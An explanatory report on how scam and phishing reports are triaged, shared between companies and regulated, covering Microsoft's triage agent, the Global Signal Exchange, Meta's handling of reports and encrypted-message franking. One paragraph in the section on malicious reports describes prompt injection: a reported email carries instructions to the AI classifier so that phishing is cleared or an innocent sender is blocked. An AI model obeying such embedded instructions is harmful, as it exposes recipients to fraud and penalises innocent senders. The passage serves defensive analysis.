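Triage usually starts by removing duplicates. In 2007, one criminal gang put a different link in each of its emails, and 60% of all submissions to PhishTank were links to 3,260 of the gang's domains. Volunteers cast 550,851 votes on these submissions, more than 60% of all votes, although a program that compared domains could have merged most of them. The British university's help desk grouped reports by subject line. This worked for forwarded emails, but about half of the reports had a vague subject such as "spam" or "scam".

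Next, software opens any links and attachments on an isolated computer, where they can do no harm, and records what happens. A link that appears harmless in this test may still be malicious, because phishing sites often hide from scanners. If each recipient has a personal link, opening it may show the scammer that the recipient's address is in use.

The service can then check the sender against a list of known senders. An employer might know, for example, that its benefits provider always writes from one domain. This check can clear a clumsy but genuine email that has alarmed hundreds of people, because it doesn't depend on how the email looks. It fails when a criminal has taken over the real sender's account.

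A language model can read the remaining reports, along with the results of the earlier checks, and give a verdict with reasons. A person reviews the doubtful cases. Asking many people to vote takes much longer. On average, PhishTank received ordinary phishing sites 11 minutes before a commercial competitor did, but its voters took about 16 hours longer to confirm them than the competitor, which confirmed each site within seconds.

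Finally, staff reply to the reporter. In a sample of 270 reports to the university, Pilavakis and colleagues found that 57% contained more than a bare report or the question "is this phishing?" In 28 reports, the reporter admitted clicking. The standard reply explained how to reset a password, but staff who answer in bulk don't learn which accounts are at risk. Software that merges duplicate reports should therefore keep each person's comments.

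### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's agent carries out most of these steps, starting when an employee reports an email. Microsoft says the agent analyses the text, opens links and files safely, examines screenshots and checks data on known threats. It closes the report itself if it classifies the email as harmless, and leaves the case open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. Analysts can correct a verdict in plain language and choose whether the agent should apply the correction to similar emails. Microsoft now calls it the Security Alert Triage Agent because it also handles some alerts about cloud services and user accounts.

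Bono tested the agent with 167 outside analysts, who each sorted 25 reported emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had arranged them. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the study, so Bono added errors to its verdicts. This lowered its precision (the share of its "malicious" verdicts that are right) and its recall (the share of malicious emails it catches) to 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

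In the best-known result, analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this assumes the agent is never wrong. The figure was 3.1 when the agent had 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the queued emails were malicious. In its launch announcement, Microsoft wrote "6.5X more malicious alerts" and left out both "per minute" and the assumption. Most of the gain came from analysts not having to read the emails the agent had dismissed.

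Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 100 of them malicious. At 80% precision and recall, the agent passes 100 emails to the analysts, 80 of them malicious, and closes the other 900, including 20 malicious ones. At the rate in Bono's trial, the analysts then confirm about 70 of the 80. Unaided analysts reading all 1,000 would find about 80 malicious emails but also wrongly flag about 315 harmless ones. With the agent, analysts read 100 emails instead of 1,000 but may miss a few more attacks, although the trial's difference in recall was not statistically significant.

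Asking analysts to double-check the agent's "harmless" verdicts may not help much. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has dismissed. An employer could instead give them a random sample of those emails with the verdicts hidden, and use the results to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

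### What outside tests found

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published error rates for its agent. The closest evidence comes from tests of general-purpose models. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives these results for emails in English:

| Model | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% |
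| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the difference between catching 88.9% and 100% is a single email. The false alarm rates are more reliable because they are based on more emails. At those rates, 1,000 reports that included 900 harmless emails would produce about 22 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4 and 217 with Grok-3. Language also made a large difference, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 30.6% of legitimate emails in Bangla. The models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but reported emails are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary ones because each has already made somebody suspicious.

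*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used newer models, but on computer security alerts rather than reported emails. One lightweight model closed 31 alerts that belonged to real attacks. The researchers then added a rule that let it close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and rated the risk low enough. This kept 14 of the 31 open but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

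When the researchers ran the same model again on 169 alerts, with its randomness turned off, it gave the same verdict every time. If ten people report one email and the agent checks each copy separately, it may make the same mistake ten times. A safer system would merge the ten reports, then send the email to a human reviewer if the agent's verdict contradicts so many reports.

### Reports meant to do harm

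A scammer can exploit a reporting service by getting it to clear a scam or block someone innocent. Moore and Clayton warned that PhishTank was open to both. A phisher could vote that a fake site was legitimate, or discredit the whole list by submitting real banks' websites and voting that they were phishing sites. Moore and Clayton didn't show that anyone had carried out either attack.

Attackers have already abused reporting systems on other services. In *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher (2021) announced that Meta had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass reporting, or organising complaints to get someone's account suspended. The network used real and duplicate accounts to send hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints about government critics, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. A scam-reporting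 service that only counted complaints would also be open to this tactic. In the example where L is 3, four fake accounts would be enough to raise an innocent message's apparent chance of being harmful from 10% to 90%.

In South Korea, a criminal may need only one false report to freeze a stranger's bank account. Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?* describes how the perpetrator sends money to the account, then tells the bank that the payment resulted from voice phishing. The law requires the bank to suspend the account immediately, which also stops all online and phone transactions in the owner's name. The perpetrator may then demand money to withdraw the report, or leave the account frozen out of revenge. One man received 1 million won from a stranger on a Friday night, then three days of 1-won payments with threatening messages attached.

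Banks suspended 27,652 accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024, but these totals include suspensions after real scams, so they don't show how common the abuse is. In another version, the perpetrator moves money from a real scam into the target's account, so an honest report from the scam's victim can freeze the account of an uninvolved person.

Compensation could give people another reason to lie. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector* (2025) sets out South Korea's plan to make financial companies compensate victims who were tricked into sending money. The regulator also said it was working with investigators to prevent false reports.

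An automated report can do similar damage without malice. In December 2024, software from the brand-protection company BrandShield flagged a page on the video game site itch.io as possible phishing aimed at its client, the toy company Funko. BrandShield reported the page to itch.io and to the company that managed the site's domain name. Itch.io removed the page and replied, but according to TechPowerUp, nobody read the reply, and the whole site went offline for about eight hours. Itch.io's founder called the report "bogus", while Funko and BrandShield denied responsibility for the outage, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*.

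There seems to be no well-documented case of someone using AI to write many false scam reports. It would be easy to do, however, and a thousand differently worded complaints would be harder to recognise as the work of one person than a thousand copies. A reported message can also contain instructions addressed to the AI that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* found that the models were vulnerable to this. A scammer could use it to get a phishing email cleared, and a hostile reporter could try it on a forged email to get an innocent sender blocked.

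### What the defences cost first-time reporters

A service can give more weight to people whose past reports were right. At PhishTank, 44% of the sites submitted by people who submitted only once were not phishing, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. But most people have no track record. Of the 633 people who reported phishing to the British university, 497 did so only once. If PhishTank had ignored everyone whose submissions were wrong more than 5% of the time, it would have excluded 44% of its submitters and lost 8,433 valid reports.

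A dishonest user can also build a good record. One score, (correct reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2), gives a newcomer 50%. An attacker who reports 18 obvious phishing sites copied from a public list gets 95%, and could then use that reputation to accuse a real bank. To make this harder, a service could give credit only for correct reports of sites it didn't already know about. Honest newcomers would still start at 50%, so their reports should count for less but not be ignored.

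Evidence attached to a report is often more useful than the reporter's reputation. Many companies sign their emails with a hidden digital code, which lets a service check whether an email really came from the company's domain. This can expose an email forged to incriminate a rival. However, an ordinary forwarded copy may lose the code, and requiring the original would exclude many people who don't know how to attach it. Genuine evidence can also mislead, as in the South Korean cases, where the bank transfer really took place.

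Limits on how many reports each person can send hardly affect newcomers, but they do restrict enthusiasts, such as the professor who sent the university 71 reports, and organisations that submit whole lists of sites. PhishTank's two largest contributors were anti-phishing organisations that had submitted 93,588 and 31,910 sites. Attackers can get round the limits by opening more accounts. Requiring proof of identity would make that harder, but somebody with only one suspicious text to report may not bother to provide it.

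Making blocks easy to reverse costs reporters nothing, because the service can still act on a newcomer's report. It also changes how much evidence the service needs. Let p be the chance that a message is harmful, b the harm that a correct block prevents, and d the damage that a mistaken block does. Blocking does more good than harm, on average, when:

p > d / (b + d)

If a mistaken block does as much damage as a correct one prevents, blocking is justified only when the report is more than 50% likely to be right. If a quick appeal reduces the damage to a tenth of the benefit, the threshold falls to about 9%, so a single report with a 10% chance of being right is enough. The damage from a mistaken browser warning may be that small if people can click past it, but the damage from mistakenly freezing a bank account almost certainly isn't.

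South Korea has tried to make its freezes less damaging. According to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Damage from Easy Remittance Abuse to Be Blocked Faster*, a 2024 law created a relief procedure for account holders whom criminals had threatened in this way, but some people still lost normal access to their accounts for months. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that from May 2026, banks must normally decide an objection within five business days, or up to 13 if they need more documents. If the suspicious deposit is small and the rest of the account looks like ordinary household spending, the bank must promptly release everything except that deposit, which stays available for a real victim. But owners still have to prove their innocence, and they could miss a rent payment if they have no bank account for five days.

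### How people respond to a crowd's warning

A mistaken warning also affects how people treat the next one. In *A comparison of features in a crowdsourced phishing warning system*, Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues (2021) asked 438 people to judge a series of emails, with warnings from a mock system supposedly based on other people's reports. They varied how many people had reported each email, who those people were, how accurate the warnings were, and whether participants were told the accuracy rate.

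Accuracy had the strongest effect on how well people judged the emails, whether they followed the warnings and how anxious they felt about using the system. The number of reports mattered less. But the participants knew they were judging emails, and a busy employee might pay less attention to any of these features.

A longer explanation may not help either. In the ETH Zurich experiment, some warnings above the simulated emails also listed reasons for suspicion, such as a link that didn't lead where its text suggested, but these worked no better than the short warnings.

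Hundreds of people can mistakenly report a genuine email from their bank, so a warning that 400 people have reported an email doesn't prove that it is fraudulent. Readers who learn that such warnings are often wrong may distrust the next one even if it cites more reports. Instead of the number of reports, a service could tell readers how often its past warnings were correct, provided it checks the messages it warned about and counts its mistakes.

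## Do companies share the reports they receive, and act on them?

A company may sort its reports well and still miss a campaign, because many scams pass through several companies and each sees only its part. In a stock fraud that American prosecutors described in March 2025, adverts on Facebook and Instagram led people into WhatsApp groups. Scammers there posed as American investment advisers and talked members into buying shares at vastly inflated prices. A victim's broker would have seen only a customer buying shares. The FBI seized $214 million from the fraud's promoters, according to Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

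### What each company sees

In a typical investment scam, the social media company knows who paid for the advert, how many people saw it and how many complained. The messaging company can see which accounts contacted the victim, but it can't read encrypted messages. If the scammer phones, the phone company records the number and the length of the call. The bank sees the payment and the receiving account, but can't see why the customer is sending the money.

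Fraud reports are split between banks and platforms. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, notes that banks and payment companies are often the first to hear from a victim, and that this is when somebody can confirm that a fraud took place. People who only saw a suspicious advert are more likely to tell the platform, if they tell anyone, so the platform has early reports that it can't confirm, while the bank's confirmed reports arrive after a loss.

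Suppose 40 people complain about an advert for an investment app. The app may be a scam, or legitimate but annoying. If a bank customer has lost money to the same app, the bank's report could confirm that it is a scam, and the platform could remove the advert before more people pay.

Public authorities receive too few scam reports to fill this gap. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 75% had encountered a scam in the past year but only 3% had reported one to the authorities.

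AI companies may also hold some of the evidence. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline, describes a man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He used software built with American AI models to target about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. The companies behind those models may have had records linking targets who lived thousands of miles apart. But Maxwell found no AI developers among the members of the fraud-sharing schemes he surveyed. Anthropic did give Verizon records of malicious users, but this was for a study of past misuse and doesn't replace a live exchange.

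### How the Global Signal Exchange works

A consortium is a group of organisations that agree on rules for pooling their data. Oxford Information Labs, a research company, owns the Global Signal Exchange (GSE), a British non-profit that Google helped to found. The GSE's members include online platforms, phone companies and government agencies.

An organisation needs accreditation to join the GSE. It signs one agreement with the GSE instead of a separate contract with every other member, and can then share a signal with one, several or all members. Entry rules differ between exchanges. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*, which compares 12 private exchanges in the United States, found that some ask for references or an interview, and others require members to have their own analysts. Some are free, while others charge higher fees for fresher data or the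 right to ask questions about it.

The GSE's signals were at first web addresses, domains and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), but now also include phone numbers and email accounts. A signal may help a phone network block a number, but it doesn't have to include the victim's story, which could show that a call and a website belonged to the same scam. In September 2026 the GSE announced a partnership to combine its web data with phone-number data, according to Somos' *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams* (2026).

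*Let's Stop Chasing Ghosts*, an account by Google staff (Kaganovich, Naumann and colleagues, 2026), reports that the exchange grew from 40 million signals at its launch in January 2025 to more than a billion by February 2026, from over 50 data feeds and more than 100 organisations. PPC Land gives a total of 1.2 billion for June 2026.

With so many signals, members need to know which sources to trust. In June 2026 the GSE introduced a tool that lets members automatically report whether a signal turned out to be a real scam. Contributors can see how their own signals performed, and the GSE can see which sources are most useful. These ratings can still mislead if several members rely on the same faulty blocklist. This should be less of a problem in the GSE's public rankings of the internet companies that attract the most abuse reports, because those rankings use only primary sources.

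### How 91 addresses led to nearly 50,000 accounts

Britain's National Crime Agency gave the GSE 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google's staff analysed them and found a cluster of Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network in West Africa that was committing invoice fraud and extortion and impersonating government. The investigation led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026). Google also referred the case to the agency for criminal investigation.

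That is more than 500 accounts for every address the agency supplied. A service that removed only the reported addresses would have left nearly all of the network running. PhishLumos also traces campaigns from a known address, but Google could search its own records because it runs Gmail.

However, the agency could have sent the same 91 addresses straight to Google. The GSE's founders argue that their exchange does more than direct reporting because several companies can investigate the same signals at once, but the published results in this case came from one company's investigation. The account also omits the dates of the first report and the first victim, and includes no estimate of how much money the network would otherwise have stolen. Some of the 50,000 accounts may have been spares the criminals had never used.

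### What the signal count leaves out

The GSE doesn't seem to have published how many of its signals began as reports from scam targets. Several of its known sources are automated or work from existing lists. The first 40 million signals came from a domain database that another founding partner, the DNS Research Federation, already had. Singapore's government, which joined in September 2025, uses automation and human analysis to review hundreds of thousands of websites a day, according to GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025).

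The exchange can also produce signals itself. Google's *Leveraging AI through the Global Signal Exchange to tackle scams* (2025) describes a feature that uses Gemini to suggest terms connected with a brand, such as "Google Maps", and then searches the data for matching domains. One of the GSE's founders said it could generate "a vast amount of new signals". This may find scams that nobody has reported, but it also means that the number of signals can grow without any growth in crowd reporting.

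It also doesn't show how quickly a report reaches the companies that could use it. The GSE describes its sharing as "real time", but that covers only the last step. If a customer reports a scam two days after receiving it, and the bank takes a day to check, the signal arrives three days after the scam did, even if sharing is instant. In the exchange's pilot, Google planned to start with web addresses it had already acted on, according to Google's *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud*. Waiting until Google has acted makes the signals more reliable but adds its checking time to the total delay.

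Nobody appears to have measured how much loss the GSE has prevented. Aspen Institute found that the industry has no standard way to measure what these exchanges achieve. It suggests starting with the number and speed of account takedowns, referrals to the police and scammers blocked. These are easier to count than prevented losses, but a scammer who replaces a closed account within ten minutes may steal just as much. The GSE could learn more by connecting new members in random order and comparing their customers' losses before and after each member joins.

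Many members may also contribute little. Aspen Institute's interviews suggested that some companies join an exchange, and often pay for it, but neither share data nor answer requests. One reason is that companies worry about data-protection rules and about who is responsible if a shared signal leads to a wrongful takedown. Companies can also free-ride, as individuals can, because a member that only receives signals is nearly as well protected as one that supplies them.

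The Aspen Institute also heard that companies make too little use of the reports customers already send, such as by pressing "report junk" on a text. Better exchanges won't help if companies don't share those reports.

### A scheme that connects banks

Salv Bridge, which the Estonian company Salv runs for banks and other financial companies, works on a much smaller scale. When a customer reports a fraudulent payment, their bank can contact the receiving bank, which may still be able to freeze the money. Salv reports more than 60,000 exchanges between over 100 institutions in the EU and Britain since 2021, or about a thousand a month.

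The GSE had over a billion signals, but Salv Bridge has better evidence that its exchanges help victims, because a bank knows how much a customer lost and how much came back. A platform that removes a fake website rarely knows who would have paid. At least some of the money was recovered in around half of the cases that Salv Bridge members reported, and one large Nordic bank raised its recovery rate from 10% to 80% after adopting the system. However, both figures come from the company that sells the system, and "at least some" could mean a small part of the loss. The Nordic bank may also have improved its fraud team at the same time.

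Salv Bridge responds after a loss, so it is weaker as an early warning. It can protect later victims if the receiving bank closes the account, but it doesn't remove the advert that drew them in. The GSE could help with that, but banks have been slow to join. Kaganovich and colleagues list banks among its members, but in May 2026 the head of Oxford Information Labs described finance as "the next stage" and said talks with major banks were under way.

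National borders also limit sharing. In Maxwell's survey of 37 fraud-sharing schemes, 91% rated cross-border sharing as very important or essential. More than 60% had little or no significant cooperation with foreign schemes, according to Salv. Only Salv Bridge and one Nordic scheme shared personal data about suspects across borders. A company that sells fraud-detection software sponsored the survey.

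### What happened to reports at Meta

A shared report helps only if the company that can remove the scam acts on it. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%, which would still have left about 75,000 valid reports a week without proper action.

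In one case from October 2024, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter reported the account several times and asked her friends to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former colleague who had trusted the account told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had also lost money by the time Meta took the account offline.

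Almost any alarm threshold would have caught this. The reporters knew her, and she could confirm that she wasn't writing the posts. Reporting failed because nobody acted on the reports, and better clustering would not have changed that.

Sometimes a report fails even when reviewers apply the company's rules correctly, because the rules are too narrow. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the platform's policies. The other 112 or so, such as adverts for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

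An employee at Meta began circulating a weekly internal report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five advertisers from one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked.

### Why Meta set its threshold at 95%

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for adverts. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the higher prices were meant to make these advertisers less competitive in advertising auctions, and that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly.

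Under the earlier formula for when to block a message, p > d / (b + d), a 95% threshold makes sense only if a mistaken ban does 19 times as much damage as a correct one prevents. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, but it is hard to believe that wrongful bans usually do 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer in place.

Meta's finances help explain the threshold. A ban costs Meta revenue whether or not the advertiser is honest, while most of the losses it prevents would have fallen on other people. According to the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the most suspicious scam adverts and expected fines of up to $1 billion. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure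 came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Stone also said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's work. Meta had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned adverts, but Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. Reuters chose which documents to describe, and a few memos can't show everything Meta did. But Stone didn't dispute the 96% figure in his published replies.

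### What has changed since

In November 2025, Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over the previous 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far that year. Reports may have fallen partly because people have given up on reporting. These figures also cover adverts, whereas the 96% figure covered scam messages, so they don't show whether Meta now handles reports of messages any better.

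Meta also trades signals with banks, shops and phone companies through its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, which began in 2024. In May 2026, Meta announced that it was using this exchange and information from Visa to dismantle fake gambling sites with football World Cup branding, according to PPC Land.

Reporting should become easier in the European Union. Meta promised a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks, and the European Commission made that promise legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). An easier tool will probably bring in more reports, as it did in workplaces, but it doesn't guarantee that Meta will act on them.

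Three days later, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam adverts. Some of these adverts used AI-generated public figures who claimed to have made money from bogus investments. The finding carries no immediate fine, and Meta can respond before a final decision (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is well above both the $1 billion in fines that Meta expected and its annual revenue from its most suspicious adverts.

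### What the law requires

The main laws differ in when they make a company responsible for a scam on its service.

| Law | When a company becomes responsible | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | When it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam | Passed in 2025; most duties begin on 31 March 2027, and intelligence-sharing rules later |
| EU Digital Services Act | When it knows of illegal content and is slow to act; the largest platforms must also reduce wider risks | In force |
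| EU Payment Services Regulation | When somebody has told it of fraud and it fails to remove it | Provisionally agreed in November 2025; duties not yet in effect |
| Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act | Usually never, even after a report | In force |

Australia's framework is the broadest. It will cover banks, phone networks and digital platforms, and require them to prevent, detect and disrupt scams as well as respond to reports. A company must act once its own software gives it reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if nobody has complained. A platform that rated an advertiser 80% likely to be a scammer would presumably have such grounds, although the advertiser would have escaped a ban under Meta's 95% rule. Fines can exceed A$50 million.

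The Australian law also protects a company from liability for disruption it causes by blocking something in good faith while it investigates. The protection lasts up to 28 days, provided the company acts proportionately and promptly reverses any mistake. This lowers the legal risk of a false alarm, which should make companies more willing to act on weaker evidence. But a wrongly blocked business could still lose up to four weeks' trade.

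The EU's Payment Services Regulation would give banks a reason to pass on reports. If a platform had been told about fraudulent content but left it up, a bank that refunded a victim of that content could claim the money from the platform. A bank that promptly warns the platform therefore improves its chance of recovering later refunds. This incentive applies only to scams that banks have to refund, such as those in which the criminal impersonates the bank. If a customer willingly sends money to a fake investment firm, the bank may owe no refund and so have nothing to claim.

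The European Parliament and the EU's member states still had to formally adopt the agreed text, and companies then have more than a year to prepare, so no platform could be liable under the regulation in December 2026.

American law gives platforms much more protection. Under Section 230, passed in 1996, courts generally don't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users or advertisers post, even if somebody has reported it. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed two people who had lost money through scam adverts on Facebook to sue for breach of contract, because they argued that Meta had promised to act against such adverts. Section 230 still blocked their other claims, including negligence. In September 2026, three more people who said they had lost money sued Meta over adverts for cryptocurrency scams, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*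 (2026).

Other American companies have firmer duties. Phone companies must help trace illegal calls back through each network to their source, and normally have 24 hours to respond to a request. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but have usually had 30 days to do so, which is too long to stop a fast campaign. Banks may also share suspicions with each other under legal protection, but that protection doesn't extend to social media platforms or phone networks. In September 2026 the Treasury called on banks to file better reports about cyber scams, after counting nearly $13 billion in losses since 2023 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing*).

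### Does liability after notice encourage action?

Making a company liable once somebody has told it about a scam should encourage it to act, because ignoring the report could then cost it money. Meta's own analysis suggests that the sums could be large enough to influence its decisions. It calculated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. It estimated that verifying every advertiser in the world would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. At 2024 levels, that share of revenue would be about $7.9 billion a year.

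Taiwan provides the closest thing to a test. After a 2023 law on financial adverts, its regulators told Meta to verify the people who placed them and to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time, then failed to satisfy the regulators. They next told it to verify all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. The deadline for answering reports had achieved little before the fines were introduced, but the fines were for unverified adverts, not ignored reports.

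Taiwan's government says investment scam adverts then fell by 96%. Meta found in tests that verification alone immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the places that required it. The two figures may measure different things, and Taiwan had also set up a public reporting portal and its own AI system to scan adverts. Meta also found that its software showed the blocked adverts to users in other countries instead, so a national law can protect a country's residents while moving some of the harm abroad.

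Making companies liable for content once they have been notified of it can also have bad effects. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a US appeals court warned that such liability would push companies to remove anything that attracted a complaint. It could also discourage them from checking their own services, since whatever they found might make them liable. Scam reports can cause the first problem. For example, a mistaken phishing report took the whole itch.io site offline.

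A company might also make reporting difficult. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports of scam adverts, of which 180 are correct. Checking a report costs $2, and removing an advert loses $50 in revenue, so checking every report and removing the scams would cost $11,000. Without liability, the platform saves that money by ignoring the reports. If it owes $500 for each correct report it ignores, ignoring them all would cost $90,000, so acting on them is much cheaper. But suppose the platform hides the report button so that only 100 people find it, and the same share of their reports are correct. It can then obey the law for $1,100 by checking those reports and removing the 18 scams they identify, while the other 162 keep running.

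There seems to be no study of whether companies respond like this. European law has linked a host's liability to its knowledge of illegal content since 2000, and in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made people take unnecessary steps to report such content. That fits the worry, but a company may also make reporting difficult because reports are expensive to handle. Removing liability doesn't make companies welcome reports. Meta was ignoring most valid reports of scam messages in 2023, when American law gave it little reason to fear the consequences.

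The danger is smaller when the law also requires easy reporting. The Digital Services Act does this, and in its December finding the Commission called for easier reporting and better checks on advertisers (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Australia's framework will also require companies to give customers an accessible way to report scams. Letting banks and the police give notice helps too, because a platform can't avoid their reports by hiding a button from its users.

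Regulators would still need to check what platforms do after a user reports an advert. Reuters tested Meta's controls by placing adverts that promised a 10% weekly return, and the adverts reached more than 20,000 people. A regulator could place similar harmless adverts, report them from newly opened accounts using the ordinary report button, and measure how long the platform takes to remove them.

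## How much privacy does pooling reports cost?

Every company that receives a shared report also receives the personal details in it. These details can be about the person who reported the scam, other people mentioned in the message, and the person accused of sending it or receiving the money.

### Whose details a report contains

Suppose a criminal steals a clinic's patient list and texts each patient about an unpaid bill for HIV treatment. A patient who forwards the text to a reporting service also reveals their diagnosis. AI-personalised scams make such cases more likely, because forwarding a message shares any true details it contains about the target.

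People mentioned in an email have no say in whether somebody reports it. In one kind of invoice fraud, the criminal breaks into a supplier's mailbox and replies within an existing conversation. If that conversation mentions an employee's sick leave, anyone who reports the email sends the employee's medical details to a security team, and perhaps to an outside company that sorts the team's reports.

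The accused person can lose the most. Suppose a woman sells a bicycle online, and the buyer pays by tricking a scam victim into sending her the money. The victim's bank puts her name and account number on a shared list. By the evening, every bank she uses may have frozen her accounts, and other banks may refuse to open new ones. Criminals in South Korea have caused freezes like this on purpose.

A customer who is wrongly reported can live on her other accounts if one bank freezes hers, but not if every bank does. A block is justified only when p > d / (b + d), where p is the probability that the report is right, b is the damage a correct block prevents, and d is the damage a wrong block does. If losing every account does nine times as much damage as a correct block prevents, the report must be more than 90% likely to be right.

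### Reporting an encrypted message

WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The companies that run these services can't scan messages for scams or count how many people received the same one. They can read a message only if a recipient reports it. When someone reports an account or group, WhatsApp receives up to five recent messages from it, so a report about a group can include messages from people who did nothing wrong.

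The company also has no readable copy of the message to compare with the report. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) explains that the company can't easily verify that anyone sent the reported message. A malicious user could invent a scam message and accuse an innocent person of sending it.

In Facebook's solution, message franking, the sender's phone combines the message with a random key to produce a short code. Nobody can learn anything about the message from the code or find a different message that fits it. The phone encrypts the message and the key, and sends the code alongside them. Facebook can't read the message, but it signs the code together with a record of who sent it and when. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that the code fits. If the recipient reports the message, the phone sends Facebook the message, the key, the code and the signature,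 and Facebook repeats the calculation to confirm that they match.

Franking also protects the reporter, who can prove that they received the message and didn't write it. The sender loses some privacy, because they can no longer deny to the company's moderators that they wrote it. *Outside Looking In* (2022) notes that not all encrypted services offer franking.

Reporting encrypted messages also has technical limits. *Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* (2022) describes an attack that makes reports of an attachment fail. A scammer who hides a phone number in a PDF could use it to prevent the file from being reported. Even a valid report proves only which account sent a message, not whether the message is a scam or whether a criminal had taken over the account.

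Scams that depend on conversation are harder to report privately. A "wrong number" text looks innocent until the investment offer arrives two weeks later, so the moderator may need to read much of the chat. Earlier franking schemes could verify only single messages. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* proposes a way to verify chosen parts of a conversation and the order of the messages, so the recipient can leave out the rest.

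### FACTS: hiding complaints until there are enough

With franking, a single complaint lets the company read a message and learn who sent it. In *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging*, Liu, Roche and colleagues (2021) worried that, for example, a government agent who receives a leaked document could complain about it to expose the source. To prevent this, their Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System (FACTS) keeps a message and its complaints hidden until the number of complaints reaches a threshold.

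When someone writes a new message, their phone sends the server a scrambled fingerprint of it. The server encrypts the writer's identity, signs it together with the fingerprint, and sends the result back as a tag. The phone attaches the tag to the message, and it stays there when people forward the message.

The server also keeps a public table of 96 million positions, all set to 0 at the start of the day. The table takes up only 12 megabytes and has room for a million complaints. With a threshold of 100 complaints, each tag corresponds to about 740 random positions, which only people who have received the message can work out. Each user can change only their own random set of about 473,000 positions.

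When a user complains, their phone looks for positions that belong to both sets and still contain a 0, and changes one of them to 1. At first there are three or four such positions on average. If there are none, the phone changes another of the user's positions instead. Either way, the server learns that this person has complained, but not about what.

The phone then counts the 1s among the message's positions. A million unrelated complaints would have set about eight of the 740 positions to 1 by chance, and the phone allows for that. If the count is high enough, the phone sends the message and its tag to the server, which can then decrypt the writer's identity.

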